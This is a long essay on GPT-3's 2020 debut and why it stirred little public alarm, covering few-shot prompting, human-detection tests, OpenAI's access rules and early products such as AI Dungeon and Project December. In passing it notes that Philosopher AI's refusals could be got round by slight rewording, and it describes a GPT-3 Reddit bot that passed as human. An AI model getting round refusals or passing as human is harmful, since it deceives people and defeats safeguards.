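# GPT-3's debut during the COVID-19 pandemic and why it drew little mass concern

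## What GPT-3 was and what happened in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. It can therefore continue any text it is given. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described it in a research paper on 28 May 2020 and gave selected developers access two weeks later. Demonstrations amazed many technologists that July, and in September The Guardian published an opinion piece attributed to GPT-3. There was little sign of alarm outside those circles. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot from the same family of models, and AI became a common topic of conversation.

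People usually say GPT-3 drew little mass concern in 2020 either because the COVID-19 pandemic took up the public's attention or because ordinary people could not use the model. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what GPT-3 could do at the time and how awkward it was to use.

### Predicting the next piece of text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this increase in scale is why GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 mostly could not.

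GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from a filtered copy of the public web, with books and Wikipedia added. At each point in the text, it assigned a probability to every possible next token and received a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. To write, the finished model computes the probabilities, the software picks a token and adds it to the end of the text, and the cycle repeats. GPT-3 had no separate store of facts and no module for grammar or arithmetic. It learned whatever it knew of facts, grammar and arithmetic because they help predict text.

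None of this would have been very surprising if the result had only been smoother prose. What Brown and colleagues put in their title was something else. The usual way to make a language model do a particular job was to train it further on thousands of labelled examples of that job, sometimes hundreds of thousands. They did no further training. They put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue, and let the model carry on the pattern. This is few-shot prompting. Here is a small prompt of that kind, modelled on their test of grammar correction:

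```
Correct the English.
She no went to the market. -> She did not go to the market.
They was late again. -> They were late again.
He have two brother. ->
```

The likely continuation is "He has two brothers." The examples change which continuation is probable without changing the model's parameters. A GPT-3 prompt and its continuation had to fit within 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for ten to a hundred examples.

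Examples in the prompt could improve GPT-3's results a great deal. In one test, the researchers inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and had the model recover the original. It succeeded about 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example, and 67% with a full set of examples. With examples in the prompt, it also got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones, but only around a tenth of five-digit ones. These results no longer reflect what the strongest models can do. By late 2026, those models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

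### A question was only more text

GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, and not yet to follow instructions or hold a conversation. If someone typed a question, the model produced text that could plausibly follow that question in a document. This was often an answer, but it could also be another question, as in an exam paper or a list of essay topics.

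Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of some random web page. Brown and colleagues had the same problem. When they gave the model the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. They fixed this by placing three complete news articles before the headline, after which the model reliably wrote news.

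Users had to find tricks like this for themselves. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access, explains in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that he could get answers only by first supplying a prompt of five questions with their answers, a format OpenAI suggested. The model then correctly named the highway from Oakland to North Lake Tahoe and the player Capablanca beat for the world chess title. But it also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, that the sun has one eye, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. It almost never replied that a question made no sense, though Lacker pointed readers to another user's prompt that got it to handle nonsense questions properly. A newcomer therefore had no easy way to tell whether a failure came from the model or the prompt.

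Even small changes in a prompt's wording affected the model's output. *GPT-3* (July 2020), a blog post on writing fiction with the model, compared four nearly identical prompts for the opening of a story and found that quality varied widely between them. In 4 of 24 attempts, the model produced something like a summary or a copyright notice instead of a story.

OpenAI later described the situation in much the same terms, writing in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that users could coax GPT-3 into performing tasks with "carefully engineered text prompts". The accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model do what it is asked. Contractors had to write the plain instructions needed to begin this training, because customers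 seldom sent such prompts to the ordinary GPT-3 models. Presumably the customers had learned that simply asking did not work very well, or had never thought to try.

People who came across a GPT-3 essay in 2020 saw fluent, finished writing, but not the prompt behind it or the attempts its author had discarded. If they had tried the model themselves without practice, they might well have got a copyright notice instead of an essay.

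### Could people tell its articles from human ones?

The result in the GPT-3 paper that looks most like a reason for public alarm comes from a test of whether people could tell the model's news articles from human ones. Brown and colleagues took 25 news articles of about 200 words each from newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article for each headline and subheading. To keep people from choosing the best outputs, they had software generate five versions of each article and keep the one closest in length to the original. Participants then read 25 articles, about half written by people and half by the model, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

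The researchers repeated this with eight model sizes, recruiting about 80 people in the United States for each through an online platform. They also ran a control to check whether participants were paying attention, using deliberately bad articles from a small model with no example articles to work from and extra randomness in its output.

Participants were right about 86% of the time on the control articles, which shows they were paying attention. On articles from the full-sized GPT-3, they were right about 52% of the time, with a margin of error (49% to 54%) that includes the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages leave out "I don't know" answers. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the models grew, from 76% for the smallest ordinary model to 55% for the second largest, even though people spent longer on each article as the models improved. Accuracy was again 52%, against 88% for the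 control, in a smaller follow-up that used 12 Reuters world news stories and generated articles of about 500 words.

GPT-3 could write short news items that ordinary American readers could not reliably identify as machine-written, even when warned in advance to look for machine writing. That was new, and Brown and colleagues themselves called it "a concerning milestone" in their discussion of misuse.

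The quiz tested only whether articles seemed human, not whether they were true, and participants were told not to look anything up. The article that fooled the most people, with only 12% of verdicts correct, was about a split in the United Methodist Church. It said the Evangelical United Brethren broke away in 1968, when in fact they merged with the Methodists that year to form the denomination. An editor checking an encyclopedia would have caught the error. The easiest article to spot, about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, had the television host Megyn Kelly repeating "You can change your mind" three times in a row, and even there only 61% of verdicts were correct.

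The 52% figure also came from readers who had seen hardly any such text before. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports a test of five people with long practice in using language models. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the later test used different articles and only five hand-picked people. Still, the later articles came from much stronger models than GPT-3, which suggests that the 52% reflected readers' inexperience in 2020 at least as much as the model's skill.

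A few hundred people took the quiz for $12 each, and nobody asked them whether the experience had worried them.

### What the authors admitted

Brown and colleagues devoted a section of the paper to GPT-3's weaknesses, and it reads as fairly candid. Over longer passages, the model repeated itself, lost coherence, contradicted itself and sometimes added an unrelated sentence. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. On some tasks that required comparing two pieces of text, it did little better than chance. It scored 49% on one that asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, about what random guessing would get.

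"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognised a task it had already met in its training text. The answer probably varied by task. Unscrambling made-up strings seemed to be learned from the examples, while translation must have been learned in training, since a few sentences are not enough to teach a language.

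Brown and colleagues also admitted problems with the whole approach. Training gave every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. The model had no experience of the physical world, and it had processed far more text than a person meets in a lifetime. It was expensive and inconvenient to run, its decisions were hard to interpret, and it reproduced the prejudices in its training data. They expected pure next-word prediction to hit limits eventually, and suggested that future systems might learn their objectives from human judgments. OpenAI later trained models this way, including ChatGPT.

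A reader who got as far as this section would have seen GPT-3 as a remarkable but unreliable research system, which is hard to turn into a frightening headline.

### The year in dates

The paper came out on 28 May 2020, a few months into the pandemic. By that day, the World Health Organization had counted 5,593,631 confirmed cases and 353,334 deaths, including 98,119 deaths in the United States (*Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report*, 2020). By 9 June WHO had recorded more than 7 million cases, and the previous Sunday had set a record for new cases in a day. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced its API, which let other people's software send text to the model and get a reply. WHO's bulletin that day included a warning that infections in the Eastern Mediterranean could keep rising as countries lifted restrictions. The table gives rounded worldwide totals for the later dates.

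| Date (2020) | GPT-3 | The pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | OpenAI's researchers publish the GPT-3 paper | 5.6 million cases, 353,000 deaths |
| 11 June | OpenAI opens the API as a private beta, a trial for people it admits | Over 7 million cases, over 400,000 deaths |
| Mid-July | Demonstrations by early users spread online | About 13 million cases, over half a million deaths |
| 8 September | The Guardian publishes an opinion piece attributed to GPT-3 | About 27 million cases, nearly 900,000 deaths |
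| 22 September | OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft | About 31 million cases; US deaths pass 200,000 |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey of the field by specialists, dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, over a month after the paper became public. Even people who follow AI for a living seem to have remembered the demonstrations as the start of the event.

The pandemic column does not by itself prove that COVID-19 kept public attention off GPT-3, since some other events in the summer of 2020 got plenty of attention.

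### Coverage, awareness and concern

People who say that GPT-3 "went unnoticed" may mean that there was little news coverage, public awareness or mass concern. News coverage is how much the press publishes about a subject. Public awareness is how many people have heard of it and have some idea what it is. Mass concern is widespread worry about AI in the general population, whether about jobs, fake news or existential risk, which is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. News coverage does not always make people aware of a subject, and awareness does not always make them worried.

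GPT-3 received press coverage from the start. On the day the API opened, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported the launch and noted that OpenAI had once held back its text generator for fear of misuse. But The Next Web is a technology site whose readers mostly followed technology already, so coverage like this could leave the wider public unaware of the model.

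Use of GPT‑3 could also grow without people being aware of it. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021) that more than 300 applications were using the model, together producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Much of that text must have reached people through products with other names, and someone using a search box or a writing aid had no particular reason to ask what was behind it.

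People who knew about GPT-3 were not necessarily worried by it. Lacker knew it better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, and he ended his post by hoping that engineers would put such models into real products and advising readers to join the waiting list. By the time of the Microsoft deal, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). These applications are strong evidence of interest among developers, but very little evidence of what the public thought. If anything, they suggest that many of the people who knew most about GPT-3 were more eager than afraid.

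A person can worry about robots taking jobs without having heard of GPT-3, so a poll showing unease about AI in 2020 would not show that GPT-3 caused it. The question is why no mass concern followed the model's release, even though it received coverage and specialists were certainly aware of it.

### Two explanations and what each would predict

The first explanation is that the pandemic crowded out news of GPT-3. Newspapers have limited space, and people have limited attention and perhaps a limited capacity for worry. In 2020 the virus took up a very large share of all three. On this account, GPT-3 could have alarmed people had it arrived in a different year.

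If the pandemic pushed AI out of public attention, AI coverage should have fallen in the spring of 2020 as pandemic coverage rose, and so should coverage of other subjects unrelated to the virus. Worry about other dangers, such as climate change, should also have dropped, since there is no obvious reason for the pandemic to have displaced only AI. When pandemic coverage later declined, AI should have regained its prominence in the news and in people's minds without any new product. GPT-2 is a useful comparison because OpenAI announced it in February 2019, before the pandemic, with public warnings about misuse. If a quiet news year is what it takes for a language model to frighten the public, GPT-2 should have come closer to doing so than GPT-3, allowing for the fact that it was a much weaker model.

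The second explanation is that there was no public product for text generation. People learned about GPT-3 from screenshots and articles, and a screenshot of good writing looks like any other good writing. People are struck by it only when they type something of their own and watch the reply appear. If this is right, GPT-3 would have caused little mass concern even in a year with no other news.

On this account, by contrast, concern should have stayed low through 2021 and most of 2022, however much the pandemic receded, and then risen soon after a product reached the public, even if the underlying model had improved only modestly. In 2020, people with access to GPT-3 should have reacted much more strongly than people who only read about it.

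GPT-3 may have drawn little public attention because access was restricted, or because it was a tool for developers, with nothing as simple as a chat window for everyone else. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so that developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. If restricted access was the obstacle, attention should have jumped around then. If the obstacle was the lack of a simple interface for the public, the jump should have come only with ChatGPT.

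The two explanations can both be partly true. The pandemic may have shortened the life of the July story, while the lack of a product kept it from spreading far in any case. The two effects are hard to separate using evidence from 2020 alone, because for most of that year the virus dominated the news and almost nobody could use the model. Periods when only one of these conditions held are more useful for comparison, especially the months of 2022 when pandemic news had declined and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

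## Who could use GPT-3, and on what terms

Few people could use GPT-3 directly in 2020, because OpenAI offered it only to developers in a closed trial. But some of those developers ran games and websites that anyone could open, and at least two of these let people talk to GPT-3 in a chat window, two years before ChatGPT. If many people used these products and knew they were running on GPT-3, the lack of a public product from OpenAI cannot explain much of why GPT-3 drew little mass concern.

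### From applicant to user

When GPT-3 launched in June 2020, people who wanted to use it had to request access and join a waiting list. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would admit only qualified customers, who could use the API free for two months. A few organisations had tested it before the launch, including Reddit, the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet and Replika, a companion chatbot. In September, OpenAI wrote that tens of thousands of people had applied to its separate programme for researchers and that OpenAI was starting with "a very limited number", giving priority to work on fairness.

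People with access could connect their own software to the model or use the Playground, a web page where they typed a prompt and the model continued it. The Playground required no programming, so getting access was probably harder than learning to use the model. By March 2021 the Playground included a library of starter prompts, and OpenAI reported that many of the developers using GPT-3 had no conventional background in AI or software.

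The free period ended on 1 October 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap* listed the new prices, which the independent researcher Gwern Branwen had posted on Reddit. The free tier lasted for 100,000 tokens or three months, whichever came first. For $100 a month, a customer got 2 million tokens and paid 8 cents for each further thousand. For $400 a month, a customer got 10 million. Synced (2020), an AI news site, reported worries that start-ups could not afford these prices. One sceptic asked in Tech Monitor (2020) whether people would pay five or ten cents for an article summary. OpenAI told Tech Monitor that the API remained in a limited private beta, with no date for general release.

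These prices were no great obstacle to a curious person who already had access, since 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, but they made it hard to offer GPT-3 to the public for free. Jason Rohrer, a game designer who built a chatbot on the model, complained to the programming podcast CodeNewbie that OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the reply. A chatbot has to resend the conversation so far with every message, because the model otherwise has no record of it. At the later price of about $60 per million tokens, a reply late in a long conversation, with the 2,048-token limit nearly full, cost about 12 cents. If a million people had each exchanged ten such messages a day, the total would have been $1.2 million a day.

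Developers admitted to the beta could only experiment, and they needed a second approval before releasing an application to other people. On the pre-launch form, OpenAI required a short video of each feature, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Applicants also had to describe their users and their safeguards, such as content filters or limits on output length. OpenAI typically replied within two business days, sometimes with a refusal. Tingiris (2021), in *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a handbook for developers, advised reading the rules before spending much time on an application, because the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow it was to submit it.

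OpenAI could also withdraw access. Its stated grounds included harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). An application could lose access if it had too few guardrails against misuse by its users.

### Why OpenAI sold access instead of publishing the model

AI labs often published a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run it. OpenAI gave three reasons for not doing this with GPT-3. Selling access through an API would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford the API. The API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas it could never take back weights it had published.

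Critics focused on the money. TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* (2020) argued that labs dependent on wealthy technology companies and venture capital face pressure to build profitable products. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would commercialise some of its technology, so TechTalks found the API unsurprising. IT Pro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* described the launch as "bucking the non-profit principles" on which OpenAI was founded. OpenAI was open about the commercial motive, though, and listed revenue first among its three reasons for offering the API.

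The argument about running costs was convenient for OpenAI but largely correct. VentureBeat put GPT-3's memory requirement at more than 350 gigabytes. Even GPT-2, with less than a hundredth of the parameters, needed a graphics card costing $7,000 to $10,000 by Rohrer's estimate. Few people would have run GPT-3 at home, but other companies could have hosted it and offered it to the public without OpenAI's review, which is roughly what happened with GPT-2.

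### The precedent of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, citing the risk of misuse, and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers reacted badly. They called the danger overblown or the company disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. VentureBeat reported that other critics objected because scientists without the money to replicate GPT-2 could not check the results.

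OpenAI released smaller versions in stages and studied how people used them. It published the full model that November, after finding "no strong evidence" of misuse.

IT Pro used the phrase "too dangerous to make public" in its headline for the GPT-3 API launch in June 2020. That description had been applied to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in full seven months earlier without any obvious disaster following. Readers of the technology press therefore got a warning of sorts about GPT-3, but they also had some reason to discount it.

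People disputed again in March 2025 whether OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had been sensible. In a post on its approach to safety, OpenAI attributed its handling of the model to a belief it now considered outdated, that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. On that belief, it wrote, safety lessons came from treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions and rejected this account. He wrote that none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden leap. The company had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, the same approach it now recommended as iterative deployment. Brundage worried more that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, so that a company would keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming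 evidence of imminent danger.

If OpenAI's later account is right, the alarm of 2019 was excessive and the public overlooked little by staying calm in 2020. But if Brundage is right, the staged release may have helped prevent harm, so the lack of visible harm is weaker evidence that the alarm was excessive. The outcome does not settle the argument because no one knows what would have happened after an immediate full release in 2019.

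### How far access spread

In September 2020, OpenAI reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications, but did not say how many it had accepted. In the same announcement, it said it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and that existing customers would keep their access. International Business Times' *Bot developed using OpenAI GPT-3 poses as human on Reddit* described the licence as exclusive and noted that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was publicly unhappy with it. Under the deal, Microsoft could add GPT-3 to software that ordinary people used every day, but they got no new way to try the model themselves.

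By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were building on the API. OpenAI reported that month that GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day. That is an average of 15 million for each of the about 300 applications, though a few large ones may well have accounted for most of the total. Many of the applications used the model in the background. Viable summarised customer feedback for companies. Algolia used GPT-3 to search text by meaning, and a product manager at ABC Australia praised the way it found suitable pieces in the broadcaster's news archive for questions like "Why does a volcano erupt?" Fable Studio used GPT-3 more visibly, in a virtual character named Lucy who held conversations and appeared as a guest at the 2021 Sundance Film Festival.

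By the time OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, it had improved the Playground and added models that followed instructions better than the original GPT-3. It also published a list of forbidden content, which included political campaigning, sexual material, hate and malware. According to Towards AI, a technology blog, the sign-up form listed personal use as a possible purpose, and new users got $18 of free credit. At 6 cents per thousand tokens, that paid for about 225,000 words from the largest model.

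In the year before ChatGPT's release, people in supported countries could use a descendant of GPT-3 for free on a web page. Others mostly didn't use it because the page was meant for developers and they had little reason to look for it. The waiting list is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of mass concern in 2022, though it may have contributed in 2020.

### AI Dungeon and Replika

AI Dungeon players were probably the largest group who could knowingly use GPT-3 in 2020. In this text adventure, players type any action they like and a language model continues the story. Nick Walton built the first version at a college hackathon, and a later version used GPT-2. Walton at first released only a script that programmers could run, but people downloaded it 100,000 times in a week and a million times in about a month, according to Tech Buzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A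 Tavern*. The game had passed a million players by mid-February 2020, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

This fits poorly with both explanations. A text-generating game had reached a large audience before the virus took over the news, and there is little sign that it frightened its players. However, the game ran on GPT-2, which quickly lost track of a story, and people expect surprises from a fantasy game, so a character talking nonsense did not suggest much about the future of office work.

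AI Dungeon made GPT-3 available to paying subscribers in July 2020 under the name Dragon. Its *Dragon Model Upgrade* advertised "a GPT-3 based model" and called the change a paradigm shift for games. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that a subscription cost $10 a month and quoted Walton saying that players could tell very clearly when they had been switched to the new model. There was also a free trial week.

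Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer who had published on the risks of advanced AI, used that trial. In *GPT-3 space opera*, Sotala (2020) wrote that the results "felt… scary". Sotala had already read transcripts of other people's games with Dragon, but found it quite different to type in something random and get a fitting response. This closely fits the second explanation. But it is one report from someone who had thought about dangerous AI for years, and someone playing only for fun may not have felt the same way.

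It is hard to know how many people made the comparison. Tech Buzz News reported that AI Dungeon had more than 2 million monthly active users, apparently in late 2020. Lee, in *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*, reported more than 1.5 million users and 150,000 new players a month. Both figures include people on the free version, which did not run on GPT-3. If, for illustration, 1% of 2 million players subscribed, about 20,000 people were using GPT-3 through the game. That would be a large group compared with the developers in the beta, but a tiny fraction of the general public.

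Even subscribers did not get GPT-3 in the form that OpenAI's own customers did. Walton explained on Twitter in August 2020 that a small part of the output still came from GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API (nickwalton00, 2020). The company had also trained its GPT-3 further on text adventures, blocked some tokens and given the model only about the last thousand tokens of the story. One customer, who had subscribed specifically to get GPT-3, asked where Walton had disclosed any of this.

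Replika, an app for open-ended conversation, is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because GPT-3 wrote only part of what its users read. *Bots Don't Need Social Distancing*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the app had hundreds of thousands of users, who sent an average of 70 messages a day, and that it had recently moved to GPT-3. Summify's machine-generated summary of an interview with Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, puts GPT-3's share at about one reply in five, with the rest coming from other models and scripted text.

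The arrangement did not last long either. According to Time.Graphics, a site of user-made timelines, Replika began moving to a much smaller model of its own by the end of 2020 to give its developers more control. *Replika*, a page by an AI consultant, says the company made such changes without announcing them, and that by February 2022 the app ran on a version of GPT-2. None of these sources is strong, but they agree that Replika used GPT-3 only temporarily and only in part. Someone who confided in a Replika in the autumn of 2020 was attached to a character with a name and a face, and very likely did not know which of its sentences came from OpenAI's model.

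### Philosopher AI and Project December

Philosopher AI was one of two smaller projects that were more open about GPT-3. Murat Ayfer, a programmer in Vancouver, built the website, where visitors entered a topic and received a short essay on it. The Next Web's *This Philosopher AI has its own existential questions to answer* (2020) named GPT-3 as the model behind the site and invited readers to try it. The site discussed the meaning of life but refused many sensitive questions, although slight rewording could get past the refusal. Ayfer described the project as an experiment in the safety and reliability of the output. Visitors therefore had only restricted access to GPT-3, one essay at a time.

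In the autumn of 2020 somebody used Philosopher AI to run a Reddit account named thegentlemetre, which posted for over a week before a user noticed it was a bot. Gizmodo reported that one clue was the length of its answers, which tended to be six paragraphs, the limit for a Philosopher AI essay. Ayfer confirmed the source and fixed the site's faulty bot detection. The Next Web (2020) took the episode as a demonstration of GPT-3's dangers. The people who had replied to the account did not know they were interacting with GPT-3, so they could hardly have been alarmed until they read about it.

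Rohrer's Project December was the closest thing to ChatGPT available to the public in 2020. Rohrer wrote it in August of that year without permission to use GPT-3. He used a beta login that a Twitter follower had lent him, according to *The Jessica Simulation*, a San Francisco Chronicle feature (Fagone, 2021). An account cost $5, and users chatted with a ready-made character or one they described themselves. They chose whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 would play the character.

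The price kept conversations short. The $5 bought 1,000 credits, and GPT-3 used them six times as fast as GPT-2. By Rohrer's figures, a character with 100 credits could give about 16 replies on GPT-3 before it broke down and "died" on the screen. Rohrer had ruled out a free version because of what he had heard about AI Dungeon, whose free demonstrations had often cost its creator $20,000 a month in computing.

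Some people reacted strongly. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, used a short description and some old messages to create a character based on his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. Their first conversation lasted about ten hours, with breaks for sleep, and Barbeau wept during it. In the autumn of 2020, members of the public could also pay to talk to C41N, a ready-made GPT-3 character that regarded humans as cockroaches and wanted to destroy them. The customers seem to have treated it as entertainment. Rohrer dismissed the idea of a character escaping into the world as laughable, but insisted that a historic moment had arrived and "most people don't realize that".

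Neither Rohrer nor Fagone says how many people used Project December. It had its own Reddit discussion group, and one enthusiast had created about 125 characters, which suggests a small, devoted following. The wider public mostly learned of it from Fagone's article in July 2021. Afterward, OpenAI warned Rohrer that to keep using GPT-3 he would have to monitor and record conversations and flag troubling ones. He refused, calling this a gross violation of privacy. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that OpenAI cut him off that September.

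### Did OpenAI's rules forbid a general chatbot?

Rohrer told CodeNewbie that OpenAI was blocking most of the innovative uses of its model, and that Project December had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". He had an obvious grievance, but OpenAI's rules largely support his account.

In September 2020, OpenAI used its own judgement to decide which applications to approve. One of the main questions in its review was how open-ended an application was, and it considered applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse". Developers could improve their chances of approval by restricting the topics, shortening the output or having a person check it. These criteria discouraged general chatbots but did not ban them outright.

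The rules became more specific in 2021. In an undated thread titled *Safety guidance*, developers on OpenAI's forum quoted the chatbot section of what they called the "use case guidelines". It said that OpenAI occasionally approved bots for social conversation, but only with "extremely strong controls" on topics and types of response, such as a reliable way of keeping the conversation to a fixed list of subjects. OpenAI did not allow flirtatious or sexual chatbots, and it held general friendship bots to the same very high bar. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that OpenAI added detailed requirements in March 2021 and dropped the name "use case guidelines" in November, so the quoted rules most likely come from the months between.

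OpenAI's staff seem to have been unsure how to state the policy on open-ended chatbots. In the same thread, a representative first called them "a disallowed use case". When a developer objected that the documentation permitted them in rare cases, the representative said only that the bar would be high for a bot that could talk about anything. An answer in another thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, was no, on the grounds that people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or turn to it for medical or legal advice. By contrast, Packt's *Addressing potential approval issues*, from the same handbook as Tingiris's advice, described an application that answered questions only from a prepared file as almost always approvable.

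The rules caused problems for people who were trying to comply. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer wrote that a change in the guidelines had stopped a product halfway through development. The reply listed risks such as false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. The developer answered that a character in a game was unlikely to mislead anyone about medicine, and suspected that OpenAI banned romantic conversation to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI's worries had some basis, however. Another participant had tested a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter, and it gave good travel advice but then told him that racist terms were not racist.

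In 2021 it was almost impossible for an outside developer to legitimately launch a chatbot that would discuss any subject with anyone, and the cost made a free one even harder to launch. OpenAI's rules applied only to its customers, so the company could still put up a chat page of its own, and ChatGPT was the kind of open-ended chatbot that customers had struggled to get approved. OpenAI relaxed its terms for developers shortly before releasing ChatGPT. From 25 October 2022 they no longer had to wait for approval before launching an application, and from 9 November they no longer had to register it. This gave a competitor using OpenAI's models about five weeks before ChatGPT's release.

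## How the July 2020 demonstrations spread, and among whom

In July 2020, OpenAI began inviting more people to its private beta, and they started posting what they made. News of GPT-3 spread mainly through their screenshots and short videos on Twitter, which were most viewers' only contact with the model.

### From an invitation to a viral video

In mid-July, Sharif Shameem, founder of a small software company called Debuild, tweeted the demonstration that did most to start the wave, a video of a page-layout generator. The user typed a description in plain English, GPT-3 continued the text with the code for such a page, and Shameem's program displayed the result. One of his requests, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, was "a button that looks like a watermelon". Another, quoted by Business Insider, began with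 the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons.

On 17 July, Shameem posted a second video, in which GPT-3 wrote a working app in React, a popular toolkit for interactive web pages. This was harder than producing a layout, because the code had to respond to clicks. He wrote that he was still in awe.

Anyone watching a video like this can see whether a button looks like a watermelon, whereas judging a page of generated prose means reading it. The videos were also directly relevant to many viewers' jobs. John Carmack, a well-known games programmer, wrote that GPT-3's ability to "sort of write code" gave him a slight shiver. Shameem was more optimistic and told Business Insider that such tools would, if anything, increase the number of programmers.

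The demonstrations prompted others. In *I build my ideas #8* (2020), a newsletter of 19 July, a designer described being "blown away" by Shameem's examples and setting out to do something similar with Figma, a program for designing screens. Other people collected the demonstrations. Kaj Sotala, the writer whom AI Dungeon had unsettled, started a Twitter thread of GPT-3 reports on 15 July, and Synced (2020) described a list kept by Aditya Joshi, an engineer in Toronto, which included generators for recipes and comedy sketches. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter round-up, sorted the projects by type. One project turned everyday English into legal English, rewriting a tenant's complaint about mould as a sentence about a plaintiff and "toxic and allergenic mold spores".

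### Half a document makes a good prompt

Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with machine learning, gave GPT-3 the title "The importance of being on Twitter", the name of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome, and the word "It", and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The essay opens with the claim that Twitter is the last form of social life that still interests Londoners. Its narrator then goes to the seaside and finds the whole place "twittering like a starling-cage". Klingemann called the essay "another attempt at a longer piece" in a tweet of 18 July, which is reproduced in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *An AI walks into a bar, and it writes an awesome story*.

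The day before, an investor who tweets as "delian" had given GPT-3 the first half of a memo about a health company. According to Business of Business (2020), the model continued it with several fairly cohesive paragraphs, including a section on risk and long-term strategy. The investor concluded, in capitals and with swearing, that people like him were finished. 9elements' *GPT-3 might be the iPhone moment for AI* reported that someone else gave the model half a blog post on running an effective board meeting. It produced a three-step process for recruiting board members, which was plausible for a business blog but slightly off topic.

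These prompts suited a base model very well, because a half-written memo already has a subject, a style and an obvious next part. The demonstrations therefore showed GPT-3 doing the kind of task it did best.

### A demonstration that included the failures

Kevin Lacker's question-and-answer test, *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, also circulated that month and was unusual in showing many mistakes. Lacker printed whole runs of questions. In the first, GPT-3 said that dogs are loyal, that a frog has four legs, and that animals don't have three legs because they would fall over. Lacker wrote that ten years earlier he would have assumed he was talking to a person.

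The model did much worse when it had to keep track of several things. Lacker asked what was left in a box of two shoes after he added a pencil and removed one shoe, and GPT-3 answered that a shoe was left. It gave the number before 10,000 as "nine thousand and ninety-nine". It could write a correct line of code for reversing a list, but it got the order wrong when Lacker gave it eight numbers to reverse. When he asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it recommended using a sporgle, and a few questions later it responded that it understood the questions.

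Business of Business, which had just reported the investor's panic, recommended Lacker's post as an entertaining read and used it to explain that GPT-3 was a very sophisticated text predictor. So people outside the field knew about the failures too. Some of the failures, such as the answers about sporgles, were also funny, and it is hard to be very frightened of something while laughing at it, although Lacker was more impressed than amused.

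### The outputs nobody posted

Most people who posted demonstrations showed their best results, so viewers could learn little from them about what the model usually produced.
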